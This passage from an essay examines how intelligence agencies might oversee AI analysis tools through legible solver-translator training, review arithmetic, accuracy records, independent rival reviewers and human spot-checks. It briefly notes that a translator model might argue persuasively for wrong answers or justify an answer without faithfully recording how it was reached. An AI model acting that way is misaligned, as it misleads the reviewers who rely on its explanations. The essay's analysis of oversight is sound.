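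Kim and Lee tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver worked out an answer, and the translator rewrote the solution in a form meant to be easier to check, without changing the answer. Training penalized the translator for arguing convincingly for a wrong answer. The solver alone was right 57.0 percent of the time and the pair 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model they trained in the older way. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also has to match only the solver's final answer, so it may justify that answer well without accurately recording how the solver reached it.

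Intelligence agencies would have trouble using either method because both need many problems with known answers. An agency could use old forecasts, but some well-reasoned forecasts turn out wrong, and training on those would teach the verifier to reject good arguments. This training would be more useful for parts of an assessment with definite answers, such as launch-date calculations or whether a passage supports a sentence.

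Even there, an agency would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for readability. It might prefer the more accurate tool for a routine calculation with a reliable independent check. But when only people can check a judgment, a tool that is right 80 percent of the time is of limited use if reviewers can't tell which 20 percent of its answers are wrong.

### Relying on experts one cannot follow

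People have long relied on experts they can't follow, but they can often check those experts in other ways. A patient who can't evaluate a surgeon's technique can find out how often the surgeon's last 300 operations succeeded. The patient can also ask a second surgeon whether to operate at all, and may learn that this operation is a mistake. So it may not be unfair to demand more of an AI system than of these experts.

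According to a Cipher Brief article proposing AI-based analysis, such systems would make analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history". That is an exaggeration, since Canadian analysts' forecasts from 2005 onward have been scored in detail. But software could make records of accuracy much more common, and a good enough record can be a reason to overrule a tool less often.

If a tool is right on 90 questions out of 100, and reviewers accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as the people in Palod and colleagues' study who saw both sides, they would accept about 61 of the 90 right answers and reject about 5 of the 10 wrong ones. That is 66 good decisions, compared with 90 if they accepted everything. Review at those rates is worthwhile only if releasing a wrong answer does more than about five and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible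 for a judgment about war but not for a routine summary. The tool in the study was wrong half the time, so real reviewers would also learn to accept more answers from a better one.

An independent rival can sometimes identify the ten wrong answers, which a record can't do. If three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on fewer than 1 percent of questions. When they agree, they will be right more than 98 percent of the time. Agreement among copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because the copies share errors. Agreement among models from different companies falls somewhere in between, since they learn from much of the same text.

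A rival reviewer also needs a reason to look for faults and enough skill to find them. Experiments in which two models debate suggest that AI can partly fill this role, but a human rival may know things that aren't in any file. Agencies could gradually lose such people. Junior analysts are the future reviewers, and *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that writing with AI may reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which they develop judgment.

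An agency could have a few analysts answer a sample of questions from the same files without the drafting tool. If they put the chance of a missile test at 40 percent and the estimate in the tool's draft is 70 percent, the supervisor has a good reason to review that draft closely. The practice would also keep some analysts able to do the work themselves.
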